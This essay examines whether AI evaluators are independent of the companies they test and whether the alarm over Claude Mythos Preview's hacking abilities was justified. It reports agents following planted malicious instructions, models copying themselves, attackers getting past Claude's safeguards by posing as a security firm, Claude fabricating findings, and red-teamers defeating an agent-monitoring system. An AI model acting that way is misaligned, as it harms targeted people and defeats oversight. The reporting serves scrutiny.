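Some financial ties remain. METR receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets much of its money from Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor. METR doesn't depend on him alone, but a reader could fairly ask whether a company's shareholder should help fund the people who examine it.

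A related problem, according to Leicht, is that the same donors often finance both evaluators and the policy groups that want governments to require evaluations, so the policy groups are in effect lobbying for their sister organisations' future income. Epoch AI, which compiles much of the data on AI progress, relies heavily on one such donor, Coefficient Giving, which Dustin Moskovitz finances. Epoch AI's *Funders* records a grant of about $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Leicht also cites Dan Hendrycks, who helped to draft SB 1047 while he was involved in the evaluation company Gray Swan. Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict of interest, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost some support because of it.

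Shared donors could influence which dangers evaluators study and how urgently they write about them. But donors are a poor explanation for a particular score, because they can't make a model pass a test. METR has also published results that its donors might not have liked. In its 2025 randomized trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their work when they could use AI.

Access is a more serious weakness than money. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026) reports that some testers were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often shared a single connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former METR employee, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side" because companies give access voluntarily.

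These limits mostly make test results more reassuring. A tester with three days and a usage cap will find less of what a model can do than an attacker with three months, and an evaluator who wants to be given access again has a reason to soften the wording. The evaluators' dependence on developers is therefore little reason to think that evaluators exaggerate the danger.

Better tests also cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of a well-known hacking test would require his company to buy information about unpublished software flaws. Each one can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

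Secrecy makes the arrangement harder for outsiders to judge. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that when METR tests an unreleased model, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer they are working with, and they use a codename. Developers probably wouldn't grant access without such discretion. METR has still reported findings that embarrass them. In October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, after trying for three weeks to defeat it.

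### Governments that test their suppliers

Taxpayers fund AISI, so it doesn't need to please a developer or a donor to keep its funding. But the British government wants things from the companies whose models AISI tests.

The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* both promises deeper cooperation with AISI and gives British scientists priority access to the company's research tools. The agreement isn't legally binding, according to Digital Watch's *UK partners with DeepMind to boost AI innovation*. Under a 2025 agreement, OpenAI was to expand its London office and look for places to invest in Britain, according to ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*. The government also agreed that year to explore using Anthropic's Claude in public services (ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services*).

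So one government is the companies' tester, customer and host. AISI is also a research partner of Google DeepMind, whose models it evaluates. Its *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announces shared data and joint publications. AISI's technical staff of more than 100 includes senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These ties carry the risk of regulatory capture in its older sense.

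The companies give the AI Security Institute (AISI) a lot in return. AISI says that Anthropic and OpenAI have provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. A company could withdraw that help, but doing so after years of cooperation with a government tester would attract attention.

All this would tend to make AISI gentler, but the institute also benefits from alarm, because a tester that found nothing would attract less interest from other countries. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* reports that after AISI tested Mythos Preview, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many other countries were extremely interested in learning from its work.

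AISI's conduct is reassuring on this point. It published the router mistake that made Zero Energy easier, along with the test's other limitations, which it would have left out if it wanted only to frighten people. It also published the result prominently, which would be unlikely if its only aim were to please OpenAI.

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's testing centre, now called CAISI, access to major models before and after release. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* described these agreements as the first of their kind. CAISI's results are useful partly because it also tests foreign models, which it can do without an agreement.

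### Contractors and academics

A contractor that the developer pays has the most obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since their partnership began in December 2025. In an open letter, several evaluators objected to giving the embedded evaluator role to anyone who also does substantial business with the company under review, as Accenture does with Anthropic.

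Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, so it may well meet that standard. But it also earns money by helping customers use Claude, and a report that frightened those customers would hurt both companies. Anthropic's criteria would also need to cover shared customers to address this conflict of interest.

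Leicht favours commercial evaluators because they have less of a political mission than the non-profits, but in his design governments and civil society groups would hire them. The problem with Accenture is who its client is, and other for-profit evaluators could have or avoid the same problem depending on their clients.

Academics have more freedom to publish, but many of them also have links to industry. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88% of AI faculty, and 97% of those working on ethics, had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. She compares this to the tobacco industry's funding of medical research, and notes that in many fields industry funding is associated with conclusions that favor the industry.

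Tobacco companies paid to create doubt about the harm their product caused. If the comparison holds, corporate money should make academics play down AI's dangers, the opposite of what someone who suspects hype would expect. Hiscott herself mentions that executives may overstate the risks to make governments rely on them. A past summer job at Google is also a much weaker tie than a current contract.

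### What became of the embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The details took longer to settle. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets.

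Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question those redactions.

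Only METR has such good terms. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, but it is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. If SecureBio publishes a favourable review, readers won't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one. Anthropic says it will consider better terms after the review.

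METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research pace shows how much redaction can matter even when evaluators have good access. Anthropic had arranged that project before it made the September promise. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That is a decent reason, but readers must still rely on METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

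Redactions can be lighter. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR said that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements, however good the people making them. Cotra works for an evaluator, so her argument implies that the public should not settle for her own colleagues' word.

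OpenAI's preparations went less smoothly. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, Balesni said former colleagues had become afraid to speak to outsiders, which is a bad start for a programme that depends on employees talking to outside evaluators.

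On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments. Apollo will study whether models might secretly work against their developers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

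Researchers quickly complained that this was not the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow assignments, that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. In the same story, OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but agreed that the programme fell short of the pledge.

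The assignments matter more than the missing messages in judging whether capability scores are accurate. All four concern how OpenAI's models behave and whether the company would notice bad behaviour. None mainly tests how well the models can hack or assist with biology, so the programme will do little to settle a dispute about those scores.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and companies. That description still seems right after three months of negotiation. Anthropic has given up some of its power to one evaluator and OpenAI has given up less, but either company could take that power back.

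### Tests that need no permission

A tester who downloads an open-weight model doesn't need the developer's goodwill, and can spend months on the model, retrain it to expose hidden abilities and publish without approval. The developer also can't quietly supply a special version for testing. Hiscott mentions reports that Meta did this with a benchmark, submitting a specially tuned model and releasing a different one.

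In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks. It had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models have been catching up while closed ones improved.

This weakens the theory that American companies have manufactured the trend. They might conceivably arrange for their own models to look good in a test, but they have no way to do that for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which come from Chinese competitors, and no reason to want to. A competitor may have trained partly on the American models' outputs, but then those outputs must have contained some real skill to copy. The most plausible remaining objection is that developers in both countries train on similar tidy exercises, which inflates all their scores.

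Outsiders can use open models to check frontier results, but only after a delay. If open models stay four to seven months behind, they should match GPT-6 Astra on such tasks between January and April 2027, and outsiders could then test them on networks that AISI did not help build. A success would be much easier to interpret than a failure, which could mean either that the Astra result was fragile or that open models had fallen further behind.

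The US government has tested Chinese models in the same way. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with American ones and found that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department runs CAISI, presented the results as proof of American dominance, so the department had an obvious interest in them. But because DeepSeek had published its models, Chinese researchers could repeat the tests and report any errors.

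Chinese institutions, which have nothing to gain from Anthropic's share price, have also run risk evaluations. In a 2025 report, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory sorted Chinese and Western models into green, yellow and red risk zones. No model reached red, and none reached yellow for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most reached yellow for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out yellow for most of them in biology and chemistry. The laboratory also develops models, so it might prefer a reassuring result. The models it tested were more than a year older than GPT-6 Astra.

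In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, had copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. Their conclusion was far more alarming than AISI's cautious findings on self-replication, mostly because the Fudan task was easier. The model's files were already on the computer it controlled, so it didn't have to steal its own parameters or buy computing power. Testers who are independent of American companies can still overstate their results.

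### Adding up the reports

Some of these testers are more reliable than others, and although each has some interest in the results, that isn't a reason to ignore them all. One way to weigh their evidence is with the likelihood ratio used earlier for company announcements. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose a reader thinks a danger is 50% likely to be real. A developer then publishes an alarming report, which it would do 80% of the time if the danger were real and 40% of the time if it were not. The report is twice as likely if the danger is real, so the reader's estimate rises to 67% (2 ÷ 3). Suppose the reader instead sees an alarming result from an outside test, which would give one 85% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it were not. That result is 17 times as likely if the danger is real, so the estimate rises to 94% (17 ÷ 18).

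Multiplying the two reports' ratios gives 34, which corresponds to a probability of 97%, but this is correct only if the reports would go wrong for unrelated reasons. If they share a source of error, multiplying counts some of the evidence twice.

An extreme case shows why. Suppose a simulated network has a 10% chance of containing a fault that lets any model in, and that a test on a sound network always gives the right answer. An alarming result is certain if the danger is real and has a 10% chance if it is not. The ratio is 10, so a reader who started at 50% should move to 91%. If a second team tests the same model on the same network and gets the same result, the reader should stay at 91%, because a fault in the network would mislead both teams. If the second team had built its own network, with its own separate 10% chance of a fault, the two ratios could be multiplied to give 100, and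 the reader should move to 99%.

Shared access causes the same problem as shared tasks. If a developer gave two evaluators the same specially tuned model, or the same three-day testing window, their agreement would partly reflect what the developer gave them. A second team might still catch a mistake in the first team's scoring, so real cases mostly fall between full independence and none.

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled, and Anthropic's system cards gave smaller estimates, but the evidence overlaps heavily because both draw on the company's own benchmark data. METR's interviews and separate judgement add some information, but a fault in the index would affect both estimates. METR and AISI are also not fully independent of each other. AISI helps fund METR, uses METR's method for calculating time horizons, and depends on many of the same companies for access.

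AISI's Zero Energy result and Irregular's tests have less in common because the tasks were different, so their agreement deserves more weight. Tests of Chinese open-weight models have the least in common with the American companies' reports, because those companies neither supplied the models nor gave permission to test them.

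## Was the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview justified?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said the model had found thousands of high-severity software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also said AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws.

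Many software flaws only crash a program, and an attacker who wants to steal data or control the machine has to turn a flaw into a working attack, called an exploit. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presented the model's ability to write exploits as a bigger change than its ability to find flaws. A month earlier, Anthropic had described its Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. With Mythos, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could ask for an exploit in the evening and have a working one by morning.

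The search for flaws was mostly automatic. Anthropic put a program's source code on an isolated computer, had the model rank the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and assigned copies of the model to different files. Each copy could run the program to check whether a suspected bug was real, and a final copy discarded trivial reports. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely.

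Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and wanted the owners of important software to fix its flaws first. It also said it still needed safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

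### The objections

Some of the alarm went well beyond what Anthropic had claimed. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman wrote that if Mythos became widely available, every criminal, terrorist organisation and small country would be able to hack any major infrastructure. Anthropic said in its system card that outside testers had shown only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks. Mythos also had not found a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain a program).

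The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, replied to Friedman that the ability was not new. Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding over 500 unknown flaws. On CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws in real software, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos 83.1%, which Newport considered solid incremental progress. He advised readers to discount AI companies' claims almost entirely until someone else had checked them.

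The AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* reports objections from Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, who once worked on safety engineering at OpenAI. She said Anthropic had published neither false-positive rates nor a comparison with existing automated tools. She also said that withholding the model stopped experts from checking the claims while letting Anthropic present the decision as a public service. Another commentator, Ajder, thought the claims were substantial and not "security theatre".

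Gary Marcus was blunter, saying that Dario Amodei seemed to have graduated from "the same school of hype and exaggeration" as Sam Altman, according to Claw Times's summary of a Guardian article. Newport also cites Marcus's round-up of security researchers who had looked at the published exploits and were unimpressed.

flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* called the whole threat marketing. The security blog pointed out that the $100 million was credit for using Anthropic's own product, so only the $4 million was cash, and that no partner had publicly confirmed a specific finding. Both points were correct in April. The credits worked partly as a free trial of a model that would later cost partners five times as much as Opus 4.6. That is a reason to suspect a commercial motive, but Mythos could still be as capable as Anthropic said.

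Khlaaf's request for a comparison with existing tools was reasonable. Anthropic said that Mythos had found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. But a single example chosen by the company doesn't show how many flaws the older tools would find that Mythos misses, or which approach finds more flaws for the same money.

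### From 72% to 4.4%

The most striking number in the announcement was the 181 working exploits Mythos had built for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. Opus 4.6 had built two in several hundred attempts. The 181 exploits did not target 181 different flaws, though a reader could easily assume they did.

The system card describes a test based on crashes that Opus 4.6 had earlier found in Firefox 147, which Anthropic sorted into 50 categories. Anthropic gave Mythos all the crashes and ran five trials per category. In each trial, it told Mythos to start from that category but let it then choose whichever crash looked most useful. To succeed, Mythos had to run its own code and copy a secret file, but the test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences. Mythos succeeded in 181 of the 250 trials (72.4%). Mozilla, which makes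 Firefox, had already fixed the flaws in the next version.

Almost every success relied on the same two bugs. Anthropic therefore repeated the test without them. According to flyingpenguin's reading of the system card's chart, the new success rate was 4.4%, or 11 of 250 trials. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the same figure.

flyingpenguin concluded that the supposed leap was little more than a rounding error. That goes too far, because Opus 4.6 had the same two bugs available and almost never managed to exploit them. The 72% is good evidence that Mythos could do something its predecessor couldn't. It is very poor evidence of how many different flaws Mythos could exploit. On that question, the system card credits Mythos with using four distinct bugs and Opus 4.6 with one, unreliably. Four against one is an improvement, but nobody should build a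 theory on it. *Against credulous AI hype* also raises the possibility that Mythos had met the two bugs in its training data, since they were already public.

Later tests used many more flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report results from two academic benchmarks that appeared in May. ExploitBench has 41 old flaws from V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and ExploitGym has 898 from a wide range of software. Together with Anthropic's own tests, they give this comparison:

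| Test | What counts | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 engine | Successful trials | 2 of several hundred | 181 of 250 |
| About 7,000 entry points in open-source projects | Targets fully taken over | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench | Different flaws exploited, of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym | Different flaws exploited as intended, of 898 | 15 | 157 |

The last two rows largely resolve the objection about the two bugs. ExploitBench also kept V8's sandbox in place, whereas the Firefox test ran without the browser's sandbox. The two benchmarks are only partly independent, because Anthropic supported both and ran the Claude models itself. But the ExploitBench researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, checked the transcripts, and a program scored the exploits.

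The gap between the models was smaller for finding flaws than for exploiting them. In the test on open-source projects, Opus 4.6 produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity and Mythos produced 595, a little more than twice as many. Anthropic's announcement described finding and exploiting flaws together, which made the improvement in finding them seem larger than it was.

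### Could small models do the same?

Soon after the announcement, AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding security flaws, published a test that many critics took as a refutation. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight small or cheap models the faulty function from one of Anthropic's showcase examples, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight found the problem, including the smallest model, which cost $0.11 per million tokens.

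The models were also told what the function did and where its input came from. Fort acknowledged that the models had not searched a codebase or built a working attack. Their answers on the subtler OpenBSD flaw ranged from a full explanation to a confident statement that the code was safe.

Two days later, AISLE reran the FreeBSD test with a corrected version of the function. Of the six models in the published comparison, only one recognised the fix in all three runs, and three reported a flaw every time. A model that reports a flaw in both the faulty and the corrected code hasn't shown that it can tell them apart, so finding the flaw eight times out of eight is much less impressive than it sounds.

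False alarms matter far more in a search of a whole codebase than in a test of a single function. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one contains a serious flaw. A model that always notices the flaw but wrongly flags 30% of sound functions would produce about 3,000 false alarms. Reducing that rate to 0.1% would leave about ten. In this example, most of the work is finding the right function, and someone had already done that before AISLE's test began.

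Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured the effect of that help. The company, which also sells code-scanning software, tried five models eight times each on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts when given the whole file, but identified at least two of the flaw's three components every time when given only the faulty function. On the FreeBSD flaw, GPT-5.4 improved from two partly correct answers to eight when given only the function.

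Semgrep's test was also harsher than Anthropic's because its models got a simple prompt and one look at the file, while Mythos could run the software and had hundreds of attempts. Semgrep therefore showed that giving a model the right code helps enormously, but it didn't show that Opus 4.6 would have failed with Anthropic's tools and budget. A fair comparison would run the same $20,000 search of OpenBSD with both models.

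Critics also counted the AISLE result, which came from a competitor of Anthropic's, more than once. Newport listed Fort's experiment and a statement by Hugging Face's chief executive as separate findings, but a reader pointed out under his article that the executive had been describing the same experiment. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Marcus also relied on this experiment.

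AISLE's work on real software is better evidence for its position. Before the announcement, its system had used a variety of models to find 15 catalogued flaws in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort says that one later OpenSSL release credited AISLE with five flaws and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. AISLE counts three flaws for each company in a FreeBSD release cycle. AISLE chose these comparisons, and credits don't show how much effort each side spent. Still, people with a good system around a weaker model could plainly find serious unknown flaws without Mythos.

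### What the maintainers found

Software maintainers, who decide whether a reported bug is real and then have to fix it, could check Anthropic's claims without access to the model. Their experiences differed widely.

Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities while testing Mythos and fixed them in Firefox 150. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla's engineers recall that only months earlier, AI-written bug reports were known mostly as "unwanted slop" that wasted maintainers' time.

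The twelvefold increase reflects Mozilla's custom software as well as the model. *Firefox zero day Mozilla says Claude Mythos found 271 bugs* notes that this software, which let the model run tests and verify its findings, was central to the result. Nobody has published what Opus 4.6 would have found with it. Digital Citizen's *Claude Mythos Found 271 Vulnerabilities in Firefox* adds that the official advisory lists only 41 catalogued flaws, three of them credited to Claude, and describes the rest of the 271 as less serious or not directly exploitable. Mozilla commonly groups several memory bugs under one entry, however, so the entries are a poor count of serious bugs. The model's advantage was speed. Mozilla, as quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

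The result on curl, a program that transfers data on almost every connected device, was much less impressive. Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability*, reported that the first scan of curl's 178,000 lines of code listed five security issues as confirmed, but curl's developers accepted only one, of low severity. He called Anthropic's announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt".

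Defenders of Mythos replied that curl had unusually few flaws. OffSeq's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that earlier AI tools had found more issues there. Those would naturally have been the easier ones to find. But Fort later wrote that curl had a record 12 confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication. Unless the developers introduced most of them after the scan, Mythos missed existing flaws, so a lack of flaws can't fully explain its result.

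### Anthropic's own tally

Anthropic had promised a public report within 90 days and published one after 45. The update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), said about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs much of the web's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs and considered the model's false-positive rate better than human testers'. Together with Mozilla's account, this answered the complaint that no partner had confirmed anything.

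It also gave the false-positive rate that Khlaaf had said was missing. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 suspected flaws in open-source software that Mythos rated as high or critical. Of these, 1,587 were real, a false-positive rate of 9.4%. The reviewers agreed that 1,094, or 62.4% of all those checked, were as serious as Mythos had said.

That second figure is lower than the April announcement led people to expect. Carlini and colleagues reported then that contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four points, so either the sample was unrepresentative or the later reviewers were stricter.

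Maintainers were even stricter in rating severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the launch. Among flaws with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

Still, it is plausible that Mythos found thousands of serious flaws. By May, it had rated 6,202 open-source flaws as high or critical. If 90.6% of them are real, and maintainers would agree about the severity of 56% of those (51.3 ÷ 91.5), that leaves about 3,150, not counting flaws in the partners' own software. This estimate assumes that the unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones, so it may be too high if Anthropic sent out the most convincing reports first.

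Garrity also doubted the false-positive rate, because the ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. If every withdrawn report was wrong, more than half of the closed cases were mistakes. But maintainers can reject a report much faster than they can fix a flaw, so withdrawals will be over-represented among the early closures. Withdrawn reports made up 9% of the ledger's 2,736 entries, close to Anthropic's figure, but most of the other entries were still open, so the real rate could be considerably higher.

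Only 202 of the 26,153 findings Anthropic had counted by then, or 0.8%, were confirmed fixed. Anthropic claimed 421 fixes on its dashboard, and Garrity could not explain the difference. Responding to the May report in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier had already complained that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain.

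The small number of fixes doesn't mean that few of the flaws were real. Most of the findings were still awaiting human review, and some overworked maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. But the delay reduces the benefit of Glasswing, since an attacker who independently finds a flaw Anthropic knows about can still exploit it until someone repairs it. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them, so other people were evidently finding some of the same ones.

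### How long the lead lasted

Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos in tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which described the two models' results as some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. Mythos kept a clearer lead in building exploits. In May it was the only model on ExploitBench to gain full control of the browser engine using the standard software. One other model did so on two of the benchmark's 41 flaws, using private software.

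Open-weight models were further behind. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at narrow hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, they would reach Mythos's level between August and November 2026. Cheng and colleagues expected models that capable to be widely available between November 2026 and May 2027.

### Was Anthropic right?

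Mythos did improve on its predecessor at both finding and exploiting flaws, according to tests by several groups, and maintainers confirmed many of its findings. *Against credulous AI hype* accepts this, though it criticizes the coverage. Schneier said it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He may be right about some rival systems, but not about Anthropic's earlier models.

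Mythos probably broke from the trend in exploiting flaws, since going from 15 to 157 in one generation is hard to call incremental. The case is much weaker for finding flaws. Newport's 16-point rise on CyberGym halved the failure rate, from about 33% to 17%, but good new models often make gains like that. One exploit test, however, shows no break from the trend. On 12 recent flaws in smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency), Mythos took $35 million in simulated funds, about 75% more than the next model. Anthropic says its recent models' takings had been doubling every 0.7 months, and at that rate a 75% lead is less than three weeks of progress.

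Mythos was not unique at finding flaws when it was announced, as AISLE's record on OpenSSL shows. Its ability to build exploits was more unusual, but a lead of weeks or months is a weak reason to put one company's model in its own category.

The decision to withhold the model is harder to judge, because its benefit would be attacks that didn't happen. GPT-5.5 went on general sale without an obvious disaster, but it carried safeguards. Anthropic said in May that no company yet had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos. By June, it was describing the safeguards on Mythos Preview's successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as extremely difficult to break. In October, it offered security professionals three levels of access to its most capable models. This looks more like a delay to build protections than a claim that the technology would always be too dangerous to sell.

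The restriction kept most independent researchers from testing the model, as Khlaaf complained, and made smaller organisations wait for a tool that large companies were already using. Anthropic could have given some of its critics supervised access, as it did with AISI. But Mozilla made good use of the extra time, and Anthropic could not have reversed a public release if attackers had learned to get around the safeguards. A temporary restriction was reasonable given what Anthropic knew in April. Repairs have been slow since then, which suggests that the restriction protected defenders less than the company had hoped.

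## Do the capabilities show up outside the tests?

If rising test scores reflect real ability, that ability should eventually show up on computers outside test environments. Real-world incidents are a useful check because they don't depend on the testers' choice of tasks, budgets or scoring.

Reports of real attacks are a noisy check on the test results. Many victims never report an attack, and some never notice it. Investigators who find an intruder's traces may not be able to tell whether the commands came from a person, an ordinary script or an AI model. Nobody can observe what the same attackers would have done without AI.

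The hardest problem to fix is that we don't know how many of these attacks would have happened without AI. Suppose a country suffers 100 break-ins every month, and attackers use AI in 20 of them in August and 60 in November. AI-assisted attacks have tripled, but the total harm may not have changed, because the attackers may only have switched tools. Someone who counts only AI-assisted attacks can't distinguish this from a month in which AI caused 40 extra break-ins.

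### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service. On 13 November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labelled GTG-1002. *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work without help. The attackers got around Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm.

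According to Anthropic's full report, the attackers got into only a small number of the targets, and Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. The 80 to 90% figure measures the amount of work, not its difficulty, so the person who chooses the targets and approves each major step may be doing the part that the model can't.

Security specialists complained that they couldn't check any of this. One of them, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, objected that Anthropic had not published any indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as an internet address or the fingerprint of a file, that other organisations can look for in their own records. He rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". The complaint was a good one, because Anthropic runs Claude and could see what it had done, but readers had to rely on Anthropic's word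 for that and for the attribution to China.

When Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation in response to the report, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he thought companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to obtain rules that would disadvantage open models. Anthropic stood to gain from such rules and Meta stood to lose, but LeCun's remark to Murphy doesn't address whether Claude did the work described in the report. The report was also mixed advertising for Anthropic, since it showed customers that spies had found Claude useful but also that they had used deception to get past its safeguards.

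Other sources report operations like the one Anthropic described, but they don't corroborate that particular case. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that Ukrainian authorities identified malware, linked to a Russian state group, that used a language model to generate its commands. In the same article, CrowdStrike, a security company, said that a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda had used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days. That is about 18 a day, compared with 30 in the entire campaign Anthropic reported. Neither CrowdStrike nor the Ukrainian authorities were trying to sell Claude, but CrowdStrike does sell protection against such attacks, and its figure is for organisations attacked, not breached.

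Anthropic connected the campaign to its own evaluations, in which cyber abilities had been doubling every six months. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the campaign shows that the skills tested in those evaluations were of some use to real attackers, but a single campaign can't confirm the doubling time.

### Agents that reached real systems

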